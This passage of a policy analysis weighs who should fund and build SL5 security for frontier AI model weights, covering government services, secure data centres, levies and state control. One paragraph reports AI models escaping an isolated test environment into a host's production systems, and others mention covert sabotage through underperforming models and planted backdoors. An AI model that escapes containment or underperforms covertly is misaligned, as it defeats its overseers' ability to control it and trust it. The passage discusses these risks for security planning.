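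Mitch and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, partly to find out where government help would be most useful. They think the state's advantage in intelligence is greatest on strategic questions: whether foreign governments are targeting frontier models, how hard they are trying, and which methods they are likely to use. A security chief needs this information to decide how much to spend. However, one industry interviewee complained that officials mostly share technical details of current attacks, which companies can often find for themselves. Sharing classified information also requires secure meeting rooms and staff with clearances.

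The government could vet researchers in sensitive roles through ordinary security clearances, but only US citizens qualify. Brundage considers requiring a clearance for everyone unworkable, because many of the people frontier developers depend on aren't citizens. Mitch and colleagues suggest a background check without a clearance, which could cover foreign nationals and would leave the hiring decision to the company. But this would need new legal authority, and the agency that does the checks already has a large backlog.

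They also suggest a pass-or-fail check of names against security databases. Chemical plants once had to screen staff in a similar way, and that programme found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Such a check may be useful, but it could well miss a spy recruited after hiring or an employee tempted by money.

Government red teams can draw on classified reports about how China and Russia operate. They can also spend longer on each test. The US cyber defence agency CISA spent about eight months assessing one federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Nevo proposes that government teams attack important AI systems every quarter. The supply of testers limits this, because military red teams have trouble keeping staff and CISA lost red-team personnel in early 2025. A company may also hesitate to show officials its weaknesses, so Mitch and colleagues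 suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's defenders watch the attack as it happens.

Anti-tamper technology makes a device resist or reveal physical interference. Nevo notes that the US government has been unwilling to share some of its anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. Nevo proposes that agencies license or release the relevant parts, and that CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation maintain test sites where people can try to break into AI hardware. If the government has already solved a problem in secret, a company relying on its own research budget would at best waste years rediscovering the solution.

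All this supports giving developers government services rather than grants. The treasury would still have to pay, but the money would fund government testers, investigators and analysts. Without that funding, developers promised these services would only join a queue with defence contractors and federal agencies.

### Preparing before anyone knows the need

Optionality means preparing the facilities and tools now so that a developer can later adopt SL5, the highest security tier, without years of delay. Nevo argues that if US national security came to depend tomorrow on keeping foreign states out of AI systems, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. Nevo would therefore develop everything SL5 requires and leave open whether anyone uses it.

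The case for starting early is strongest for buildings, because operators are putting up data centres faster than ever, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

Preparation can be worth its cost even if the chance that the country will need the tier is fairly small. If that chance is one in ten, spending $1 billion on preparation is worthwhile when being ready in time would prevent more than $10 billion of harm.

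Some parts of an option of this kind lose value much faster than others. IFP estimates that AI computing hardware has a useful life of around four years, with better chips arriving every year. Secure accelerators bought now and left in storage would be nearly worthless by 2030. A shielded building, a tested design or a trained vetting department would last longer, so preparation money is better spent on those than on a stockpile of chips.

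Nevo says that creating the option does not in itself slow AI progress. This is mostly right as long as the restrictions stay off, though the work would still occupy scarce security engineers and chip designers.

The optionality argument is about when to prepare, and by itself it doesn't settle who should pay. A company could prepare at its own expense, but it will probably do too little, because most of the benefit would go to others. It may also hold back because governments could more easily impose a requirement on a company that is already prepared. Nevo expects that they might later require the tier, reward it or leave it voluntary. Together, the optionality and externality arguments make a good case for government cash at the early, relatively cheap stages, such as studies, designs and prototypes. They give much less support to building at full scale before the need is clear.

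### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo's proposal, which IFP published, combines cash, services and government-owned buildings in one programme. Nevo was the first author of RAND's report on securing model weights and advised on the report by Mitch and colleagues, so agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

The sprint would last two to three years. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead it, and the departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy, the NSA and the National Science Foundation would do much of the work. Nevo thinks each measure is worthwhile on its own, so agencies needn't wait for the whole programme.

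Much of the sprint is research. DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software without breaking it, and to prove mathematically that critical code does what its designers intended. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would jointly fund secure hardware for whole clusters of chips, at least until the components work in a realistic test environment. The Commerce Department would map the supply chain for AI hardware and software, from component factories to shipping routes. Nevo also raises the possibility of a strategic reserve of critical AI parts, modeled on the US petroleum reserve.

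The expensive part is the data centre. Nevo thinks that no existing site can make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top-priority state operation, and that nobody is likely to build one without government support. The plan has three stages:

1. A feasibility study looks at which existing government or commercial sites could be converted, what construction would require, which laws apply and who would run the place.
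2. The Defense or Energy Department funds or builds small prototypes that can run models but not train them from scratch. Staff learn to operate under SL5 conditions and engineers test individual components. The sites also host sensitive government work, and they can take in a model in an emergency if its developer discovers after training that it needs protection.
3. If the prototypes succeed, government and industry build full-scale SL5 facilities together. The government owns them and public-private partnerships operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Only vetted people who are necessary to the operation may enter.

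Building in stages is sensible because a government can stop after the study or the prototype if the results are bad. But a prototype that only runs models would reveal little about the harder problems of screening training data for poison and training one model across several isolated enclaves. The emergency function also has a gap, because moving a finished model into a vault doesn't help if someone copied it during training.

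Nevo puts the cost of the third stage at "tens of billions" of dollars, but doesn't break the figure down or say how the state and the companies would split it. How much security the money would buy depends heavily on whether the figure includes the chips. IFP estimated in early 2025 that a data centre using NVIDIA's H100, by then the previous generation, cost about $45,000 per chip to build. At that price, $30 billion would pay for roughly 670,000 chips and the data centres to house them, with nothing extra for security. If companies brought their own chips, the same money would buy a great deal of shielding. The estimate is enough to put the project on the scale of national infrastructure, but it is too vague to use for a budget.

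The four arguments support some stages better than others. The argument for optionality supports the study and the prototype very well, and every developer could use what is learned from them. Full-scale construction is harder to justify, because the state would have to show either that companies wouldn't build such sites with a smaller subsidy or that state ownership itself makes the sites safer.

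### Special Compute Zones

Under IFP's early 2025 proposal, companies would build and own the secure data centres. The government would designate Special Compute Zones where developers could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts, about fifty times the size of the largest at the time. Likely sites include federal land, existing nuclear sites and retiring coal plants. The government would also speed up permits and help finance new power stations. In return, companies would commit to security strong enough to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

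The main legal tool would be the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industries that matter to national defence. The government could use one part of the act to move a data centre's turbines and transformers to the front of the manufacturer's queue, and another to lend money for power plants on condition that the borrower invests in security. IFP also thinks the act might let agencies shorten or skip environmental review, though it admits that projects under the act have so far gone through review.

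The companies would mostly gain time. Spread over four years, IFP's figure of $45,000 per chip comes to $11,250 a year, and electricity costs only about 5% of that. Getting power early is therefore worth much more to a company than getting it cheaply. A company with 100,000 such chips waiting a year for a connection would lose about $1.1 billion of their working life. Connecting them a year earlier would be worth more than the $0.7 billion contribution in the worked example, and the government could provide this without a direct payment.

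Special Compute Zones directly counter the competition argument, because a company that accepts the security terms gets its data centre sooner than one that refuses. Nevo's facilities don't give companies a competitive advantage unless access to them is valuable enough to outweigh the restrictions inside.

The zones are weaker on security itself. IFP lists existing government standards that companies should meet, including the top level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors and the strictest common baseline for federal cloud services, but concedes that these aren't a complete defence against the most sophisticated attackers. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version by IFP's Tim Fist, accordingly puts the rapid development of better specifications first among its security measures. Both versions also depend on services in kind from government agencies,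 which would vet staff, attack the sites to test them, and guard and track shipments. A company could meet its obligations and still fall well short of SL5.

It also depends on permits staying scarce, which the House's energy-permitting bill could change.

IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* proposes a similar idea for FERC, the US energy regulator, but to address a different danger. A data centre can add or drop gigawatts of demand in a fraction of a second, and a saboteur could use that to destabilise the grid. IFP acknowledges that most ways to attack AI infrastructure are outside FERC's authority. FERC could plausibly require data centres to protect against grid sabotage as a condition of connecting, but it probably couldn't require shielded racks or vetted custodians for the model weights.

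## The case that AI companies should pay

Someone can accept that frontier models need much better security and still object to taxpayers funding it. Developers chose to build models worth stealing, and they and their investors expect to profit from them, so security looks like an ordinary business cost. American critics on the left and the right made versions of this argument in 2026. Nearly all of them were writing about bailouts or data-centre subsidies, so their points need some adapting to apply to SL5.

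### Who creates the risk

Companies bear only part of the harm from a theft. The state could respond by making poor security more expensive for them, rather than by subsidizing security as supporters of joint funding want. For the same problem with terrorism, one of the US Congressional Budget Office's three broad strategies was to adopt rules or incentives that make industry face the full cost, according to FMLink's *Report from Homeland Security shows why business might not provide adequate security* (2005). The economist Peter Orszag similarly told the 9/11 Commission that several sectors needed stronger market-based incentives, because the fear of direct financial loss wasn't making firms careful enough (*Statement of Peter R. Orszag to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*, 2003).

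Both methods push a company towards better security, but they affect what it builds differently. With a subsidy, the public pays part of the cost of guarding a dangerous model, so the model looks cheaper to its maker than it is. If the maker pays, the cost affects its prices and its decision whether to train the model at all. The National Memo's *The Big Whine* goes further, arguing that executives who think their own systems could cause a catastrophe can shut them down.

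The principle is less convincing when the attacker is a foreign state. Governments normally defend companies against foreign armed forces at public expense. Factories, for example, aren't expected to buy their own air defence. An SL5-type operation, with a thousand experts and up to $1 billion, is arguably closer to a military attack than to burglary. But the developer decides how many people can access the weights and where the servers are located. The principle is therefore a much stronger reason to charge companies for rooms, racks and staff controls than for counter-intelligence.

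### Whether a subsidy adds anything

Public money is additional if it causes security spending that would not otherwise have happened. If total spending is S₁ with a grant of G and would have been S₀ without it, the additional share of the grant is (S₁ − S₀) ÷ G.

Suppose a company would spend $400 million on security without government help. The government gives it $500 million, and total spending rises to $700 million. The grant adds $300 million of security, or 60% of its value, and frees the other $200 million for shareholders or more chips. Each extra dollar of security costs taxpayers $1.67. Officials can see total spending, but they have to guess what the company would have spent without the grant, and the company has an incentive to understate that amount.

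Gordon and colleagues built an economic model of such incentives for cybersecurity in 2015. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), they found that the effect depends on whether the company is willing to invest more and whether it uses the best mix of measures. The mix is important for SL5, since a grant for shielding does little good at a company that neglects staff vetting. *Delegated Monitoring in Public-Private Sector Credit Programs* (2026) uses a formal model to find that subsidised loans for risky firms can cause too much investment, and that safer firms may pose as risky ones to qualify. Similarly, a developer could claim to need help with protection it had already planned.

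OpenAI has asked for federal aid for infrastructure, though not specifically for security. Blaze Media's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026) quotes a letter in which the company sought "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for America's AI industry. The company also asked for a wider manufacturing tax credit. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that OpenAI would be among the largest beneficiaries, since it planned to build $500 billion of data centres. A credit for data centres that a company will build anyway adds little, unless it brings construction forward.

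How much security a grant would add probably varies a lot by level. Anthropic already plans to maintain its existing protections, so a grant towards those would mostly replace its own money. It has not committed to reaching SL5, so a grant for an SL5 enclave would be much more likely to pay for work that would not otherwise happen. The objection is therefore weakest at the highest level, unless developers delay their own spending in the hope of a grant.

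Small companies also pass this test more easily than rich ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends subsidised security services for small and medium-sized businesses that have no security staff. Such a business may well do nothing about security without help, but a frontier developer is very unlikely to.

### Expected rescue

Moral hazard arises when someone takes more risk because another party will bear the loss. In late October 2026, House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a non-binding resolution against AI bailouts. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that under the resolution, Congress would refuse extra funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies facing collapse because of stress in the AI market.

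The idea has conservative support too. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) welcomed the resolution and criticised OpenAI's offer of a five-percent stake to the government, because the government would find it hard to let a company it partly owned fail. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, objects to treating national security as a "blank check" for companies that borrowed too much. Jeff Hauser of the watchdog group Revolving Door Project would answer any request from the industry with "not one dollar more", according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*.

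A security grant to a solvent developer isn't a bailout, and the resolution's wording wouldn't cover it. No government can recover stolen weights, so a developer can't neglect security and count on getting them back. Moral hazard could still arise in narrower cases. For example, if emergency space in Nevo's prototype data centres is free, developers have less reason to prepare their own before training. The government could reduce this problem by charging late arrivals a high price.

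### Entrenchment

Aid can also protect the leading firms from competition. The intelligence-sharing pilot in S. 4615 favours companies with government contracts and cleared staff, and IFP's Special Compute Zones are for clusters of at least five gigawatts, which few companies could fill.

The law professor Cheryl Block distinguished overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, from covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use her distinction to call the energy-permitting bill a covert bailout. By similar reasoning, faster permits in exchange for security are a subsidy even if the treasury pays nothing.

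The harm to competition depends on how open the market would otherwise be. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the cost of training to put frontier models out of reach for all but the richest companies and states. If that is right, a subsidy would do little more to entrench the leading developers. The harm also depends on the form of the aid. An openly published enclave design could help a newcomer a great deal, while a shielded building for one developer helps only that developer.

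### What the industry can afford

Nevo's "tens of billions" for full-scale SL5 facilities is small compared with what the largest technology companies spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*. A $30 billion programme would be about 4% of that, or 1.4% a year if the companies spread it over three years. Data & Society (2026) put spending on AI and data centres by five large technology firms at about $342 billion in 2025, and $30 billion would have been about 9% of that total.

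These figures suggest that the industry as a whole could pay, but not that each developer could. Capital spending is money already allocated to buildings, chips and other equipment, so it isn't spare cash. Alphabet and Meta train frontier models themselves, but Anthropic and OpenAI can't draw on the budget of a cloud company that rents them servers. If that company built a shielded data centre, the two developers would pay for it through higher rent.

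Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing is better evidence of what a developer can afford. Townhall reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but most of that was a non-cash charge tied to shares it had promised to investors. Half-year accounts are normally unaudited, so these figures are provisional. Funding a $30 billion programme alone over three years would cost Anthropic $5 billion every six months, or 31% of its first-half revenue.

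Anthropic also has large bills to pay already. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. The part it can't cancel averages about $41 billion a year.

Investors could still supply the money. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion, and at that price an extra $30 billion of shares would dilute existing owners by about 1.5%. However, the shares fell more than 20% within about a day of the November listing, so a developer can't count on raising money this way in a bad market. Several developers and cloud companies together could cover the cost much more easily than one developer could.

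### A legal duty on every developer

Belfield proposes phasing in security duties. Developers would first tell the government how they protect their training runs and weights. As models became more capable, the government would replace disclosure with written, increasingly strict requirements, possibly based on RAND's security levels. A company that refused to comply could lose the right to accumulate the advanced chips needed to train a frontier model. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, so this penalty would be hard to evade.

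A duty solves most of the competition problem among domestic developers, because they all take on the cost and the delay at the same time. With a firm start date several years ahead, builders and chip makers would also know that customers are coming. But a duty can't supply the help that Belfield expects companies to need from their state's intelligence and security agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5.

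The US government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. President Trump's June executive order on AI and cybersecurity explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September carries no penalties. The European Central Bank was firmer with banks, giving the largest in the eurozone until 31 October to show how they would defend against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

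### Liability for losses

Under liability, a company that fails to take proper care pays for the harm that follows. If the company in the earlier worked example had to pay for society's full loss from a theft, it would buy the security programme without a grant.

Courts would first have to decide how much care is enough. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, suggests a safe harbour that would shield software companies from liability only if they had taken certain basic precautions (Harvard Gazette, *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, 2026). A safe harbour for SL5 would need a finished list of precautions, but the draft standard is still incomplete.

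Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both prefer existing liability law to new rules, but legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). Several senators from both parties want to add civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models (Grande, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, 2026). Jay Clayton, who heads the president's AI task force, similarly said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). This debate is mainly about harm that AI systems do to others, so a law written to address that harm might not cover stolen weights.

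In November the same task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that suffer AI-driven attacks and report them voluntarily and in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes its reasoning that defences which were reasonable a short time ago no longer suffice. Relief may well bring the government more reports, but it removes some of the financial pressure that makes liability attractive. For similar reasons, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) opposes a separate Senate proposal to limit cyber liability, warning in EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that it could make a bad problem much worse.

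Liability is especially ill-suited to theft by a state, because the theft may stay secret for years and a court can hardly put a price on a lost military advantage. The *Postpone the AI Public Offerings* essay makes the broader objection that liability, insurance and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards. Damages won't get the weights back from a foreign intelligence service. Liability also provides no government inputs and solves only part of the competition problem, because a start-up with few assets has less to lose than a rich rival and can take more risks.

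### Insurance

An insurer could inspect a developer's defences and charge lower premiums for stronger security. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) favoured this approach for ordinary cybersecurity in a study under President Obama's 2013 executive order, partly because companies see few immediate, measurable returns from security spending.

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often a loss happens and how much it costs. Nobody has good figures for state theft of frontier weights, and one flaw in a widely used accelerator could expose several developers at once. Insurers faced a similar difficulty with terrorism after 2001, according to Kirschner, Levy and Cordes in *Achieving Greater Homeland Security*. The Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets* describes the American terrorism programme, in which the government now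 reinsures private insurers against catastrophic losses after they pay a sizeable deductible. Under a similar scheme for AI, taxpayers would still pay part of the losses, but only after a disaster.

Insurance solves the competition problem only if every developer has to buy it and insurers price the risk accurately. It also can't supply what developers need from government, such as classified intelligence, which insurers might need themselves to price the risk.

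### A levy or a shared facility

A government could also charge developers a levy and spend the proceeds on security they all need. It might charge for training compute above a threshold. Belfield favours such a threshold as a trigger for regulation because it covers only a few companies. The four big technology companies could contribute as well. Raising $30 billion over ten years would take $3 billion a year, equal to 0.4% of those four companies' planned capital spending for 2026.

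A levy works well for funding shared research, because no developer can wait for a rival to pay. It does less about the delay that using a secure facility causes, because a developer that pays the levy but doesn't use the facility still moves faster than one that does. The levy therefore needs to come with a duty to use the facility.

A levy on developers could also pay the wages of government red teams, background investigators and intelligence analysts, though the state would still have to provide the legal authority and classified information. This answers much of the argument that only governments can supply these services, because governments can charge developers for them.

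A shared facility is riskier than shared research. It gives an attacker one building with several companies' models inside, and rivals have to trust the operator with their secrets.

### Missing technology and foreign rivals

Supporters of public funding have a strong reply where the necessary security technology doesn't exist yet. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the summary of a talk, estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. If a law required SL5 next year, regulators would have to choose between not enforcing it and halting frontier development. But this only shows that someone must fund the research early, and a levy on AI companies could do that just as well as general taxes.

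IFP's *Special Compute Zones* argues that the government should help lower costs when its own goals require companies to take risks faster. This is persuasive if the state wants spare secure capacity that no company needs yet, but much less so if a company is building a model for its own profit.

Domestic rules also don't bind foreign rivals. Belfield would extend them abroad by letting only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips, but that would put little pressure on a country that can make its own.

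A strict duty could even take away more of a country's lead than it protects. Suppose, again with invented figures, that domestic developers are six months ahead and a theft would wipe out that lead. A duty that cuts the chance of theft over a year by 15 percentage points preserves an expected 0.9 months of lead (0.15 × 6). If the restrictions slow research by 10% over the same year, developers lose 1.2 months. At 5% they lose 0.6 months, and the duty is worthwhile even before counting the sabotage and misuse it prevents. A cash grant doesn't change this calculation, because a subsidised developer works under the same restrictions.

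## The case against building the highest tier with the state

People arguing over who should pay for SL5, the highest tier, assume that somebody should build it. Some critics doubt that it is worth having, and others worry about what happens when a government helps to build it.

### Protection may buy little time

A stolen model is worth only the time it saves the thief, because rivals can get a similar model in other ways. They can build one themselves, or use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the developer sells those answers to customers. Rivals can also wait for an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

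On that estimate, a spy who copies a model on the day of its release gains about four months, and one who takes three months to get the file out gains about one month. Nevo's full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is a lot to pay for so little time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a Google memo, leaked in 2023, according to which developers had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stopped one of them from overtaking another.

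Four months is an overall estimate, and the gap looks much wider on some dangerous tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs website code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 flaws on average. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished in six or seven.

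The testers had switched off the safeguards around the closed models, so ordinary customers wouldn't get those results. Someone who stole the weights would, because safeguards built into a service don't come with the weights. The gap between open-weight and closed models may not last, since Kimi K3 took over the network once and scored 32% on the V8 test, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model.

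The four-month figure also compares only models that outsiders can test. A developer may keep its best model inside the company to automate research, so that rivals can't query it and train their own models on its answers. Suppose the developer uses such a model for six months before releasing anything as good, and an open-weight equivalent follows four months after that. A thief who steals the model at the start would have it ten months before the open-weight equivalent appears. If the model also doubled the pace of research, those ten months would produce as much progress as twenty months did before. The doubling is hypothetical, and the strength of this reply depends on the forecast that AI will speed up research that much.

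If the forecast is wrong and models lose their value in four months, they are easier to guard, because the cap on an enclave's outbound traffic has to delay a thief for only four months rather than three years. For a one-terabyte model, the cap could then be about 95 kilobytes a second instead of 10, which leaves much more room for legitimate work.

The risk of sabotage is a separate reason for protection that applies even without a long lead. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, argues that the temptation to sabotage a competitor rises steeply when two countries are nearly level and AI is starting to automate its own development. A country that lost its systems at that moment might never catch up. She admits that nobody knows whether it would have days, weeks or months to recover. Covert sabotage could be just as harmful, since an underperforming model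 wastes computing power and research time before anyone notices.

This is the better of the two replies, but if leads are short and sabotage is the main danger, less money should go to bandwidth limits, which don't keep poisoned data out, and more to data screening, clean backups and tamper detection.

Isolation can also keep a model from getting out. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame inadequate isolation and the decision to run the models with reduced safeguards. Thiergart wants developers to treat their own models as possible insider threats, though she doubts that any containment would hold a superhuman AI indefinitely. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure,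 so the need for containment is a weak argument for a joint programme with the state.

### Isolation slows research

Even the people working towards SL5 expect it to be a burden. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation of secret American programmes would reduce an AI company's productivity by a prohibitive amount. She also thinks it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to a data centre in the desert, and she leaves open whether a developer could keep serving its models at all under SL5.

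Security that slows a developer down also reduces the lead it is meant to protect. A developer that is four months ahead loses its whole lead in 40 months if it works 10% slower than its rivals, in 16 months if it works 25% slower, and in eight months if it works 50% slower. No one has measured the slowdown for a complete SL5 network, so critics' and supporters' estimates are both guesses.

Training one model across several sites is a harder problem. If a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each is stored in two bytes, two sites have to exchange two terabytes to synchronise their copies in full. This takes 20 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second, but more than six years at 10 kilobytes a second. One speculative option in the draft standard is for couriers to carry drives between the buildings once a day. If the model updates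 its weights every ten seconds, each site would make 8,640 updates between deliveries and the copies would drift apart. It is an open question whether a frontier model can learn well that way.

The developer could instead put everything in a single enclave. It would then need all its electricity in one place, and a saboteur would need to attack only one building.

The best reply is that a developer can prepare now and adopt the tier later, which is the optionality argument. Most of the slowdown begins only when the restrictions take effect. A developer that works 10% slower for three years loses 3.6 months of progress. If it keeps its ordinary practices for the first two years and adopts the tier only for the third, it loses 1.2 months. Preparation also gives engineers time to make the enclave easier to use.

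But waiting leaves several problems unsolved:

- The developer has to decide early. The draft aims for a switch within six months, which is longer than the four-month open-weight lag. A company that starts moving only after it has released a dangerous model could finish after an equivalent is free to download. It therefore has to act on a forecast, and developers and governments have no agreed warning sign.
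- The switch doesn't undo earlier attacks. A thief keeps any weights and techniques stolen beforehand, and a backdoor planted in the model moves into the enclave with it.
- The work is still slower once the tier is on, and training across sites is no easier. Research during the waiting period might fix this, but a building alone won't.
- The company has to take its best model away from customers just when that model may be earning the most. A prepared company can still refuse.

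The third of these is the most serious for a government considering construction. If nobody has found a good way to train across enclaves by the time the country needs them, a network of shielded sites could protect finished models but not the training of new ones. Such a network would still be useful, but this risk is a good reason to test multi-site training cheaply before paying for several full-scale sites.

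### Security agencies may take control

A government that owns a secure data centre decides who enters it. If it also issues the clearances, it can revoke them. A developer that depends on both will find it hard to refuse a request from an intelligence agency, and classification can keep the public from learning about the request.

There are already signs of this shift in NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security. In his contribution to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, explains that the Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while the memorandum brings testing inside the national security agencies. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system in government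 use without the government's approval.

Nguyen connects that demand to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company refused to drop contractual limits on lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Nguyen thinks NSPM-11 leaves open whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress has the authority to set such limits. Anthropic could at least leave and keep its models, but its position would have been much weaker if the Pentagon had owned its only secure data centre.

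Civil-liberties groups distrust the memorandum for other reasons. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the Biden-era memorandum it replaced came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for others. NSPM-11 has no equivalent, and it refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States also have constitutional rights. EPIC was writing about how agencies use AI, not about secure facilities, but its point about noncitizens could also matter for staff vetting, because many of the people agencies would investigate are not citizens.

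#### The House amendment on a centralised project

The fear of a government takeover has some basis in a text the House of Representatives has approved. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed new duties for the Defense Department's chief AI officer in the annual defence bill. One is to assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the amendment defines as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields.

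The assessment would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staff and security, along with emergency plans and geopolitics. The list doesn't include civil liberties, competition or public oversight, though it is not exhaustive. The department would also prepare strategies for protecting model weights and key research insights from nation-states, which is much closer to the purpose of SL5.

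The department's duty to work out how to stop the most dangerous AI systems from spreading may matter more for secrecy. For this, it could borrow from the Energy Department's rules for Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. American atomic energy law is usually read as making such information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private researcher with no government contract. A similar rule for AI could make it illegal for a developer to publish its own discoveries, or for an outside scientist to check them. The amendment asks only for a review of such practices and does not propose this rule.

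The amendment got very little public attention in the House. The House Rules Committee's summary describes it as a measure to track Chinese AI and prepare to counter hostile systems, and doesn't mention a centralised project. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, the House adopted it by voice vote in a package of 54 amendments, with 40 minutes of debate allowed for the whole package. A voice vote leaves no record of who was in favour.

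The House passed the bill on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*). It is unclear whether the final bill will include the amendment.

Even if it does, the amendment would order only a study, not construction. The administration's $46 billion request for government-owned AI computing might conceivably have included such a project, but it depends on a reconciliation package that Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* described in early December as apparently at a dead end. A centralised project is therefore under discussion in Washington but has no mandate or budget.

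#### Foreign staff

Clearances would affect many of the people who build frontier models. Thiergart estimates, from her dealings with the companies, that a very high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens and that some of them are irreplaceable in critical positions. She also considers the American clearance process too slow for the industry. China has a larger pool of talent, so the United States would give up one of its main advantages by turning away foreign researchers.

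The House has moved towards tighter rules by adopting an amendment to the same defence bill. According to the House Republican Cloakroom, the amendment bars certain nationals of designated countries of concern from the non-public areas of national laboratories, except permanent residents and authorised laboratory staff. Nevo would have contractors run SL5 facilities much as they run those laboratories. If Congress applied the same rule to SL5 facilities, a Chinese researcher visiting on a temporary work visa might be barred from the non-public areas.

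#### How much of this co-investment would cause

Governments already have many of these powers. The Pentagon pressured Anthropic without owning any of its data centres, so a developer can't escape state pressure by refusing public money. A joint programme with a legal basis could even restrain the agencies, for example by barring them from using a facility's entry rules to win a contract dispute. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits on national security AI into the defence and intelligence acts. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warns that accountability rules work only if the people who enforce them respect institutional checks.

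The form of support also matters a great deal. Publishing an enclave design or funding research with open results gives no agency control over who enters the developer's building. The developer can limit clearances to the few employees who receive secret briefings and use its own checks for everyone else. Thiergart similarly wants new vetting systems that treat any foreigner who is willing to join the American side and can pass the checks as an asset. These replies work well for money and research, but they are much less convincing for a government-owned facility, where the government controls entry by design.

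### Rivals and allies

A secure programme hides its work from everyone, including foreign governments that want to know whether it is dangerous to them. A rival that can't see inside may assume that it is, and might then speed up its own programme or attack the site during construction, before the defences work. This prediction is based on incentives rather than observed reactions, because no known facility meets SL5.

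American lawmakers seem to expect their own side to be this suspicious. Harrigan would also create a group to continuously monitor China's progress towards AGI, keep a classified database of its military AI projects and suggest weaknesses to exploit. If Congress would respond to Chinese secrecy with that much scrutiny, it should expect Beijing to respond similarly to American secrecy.

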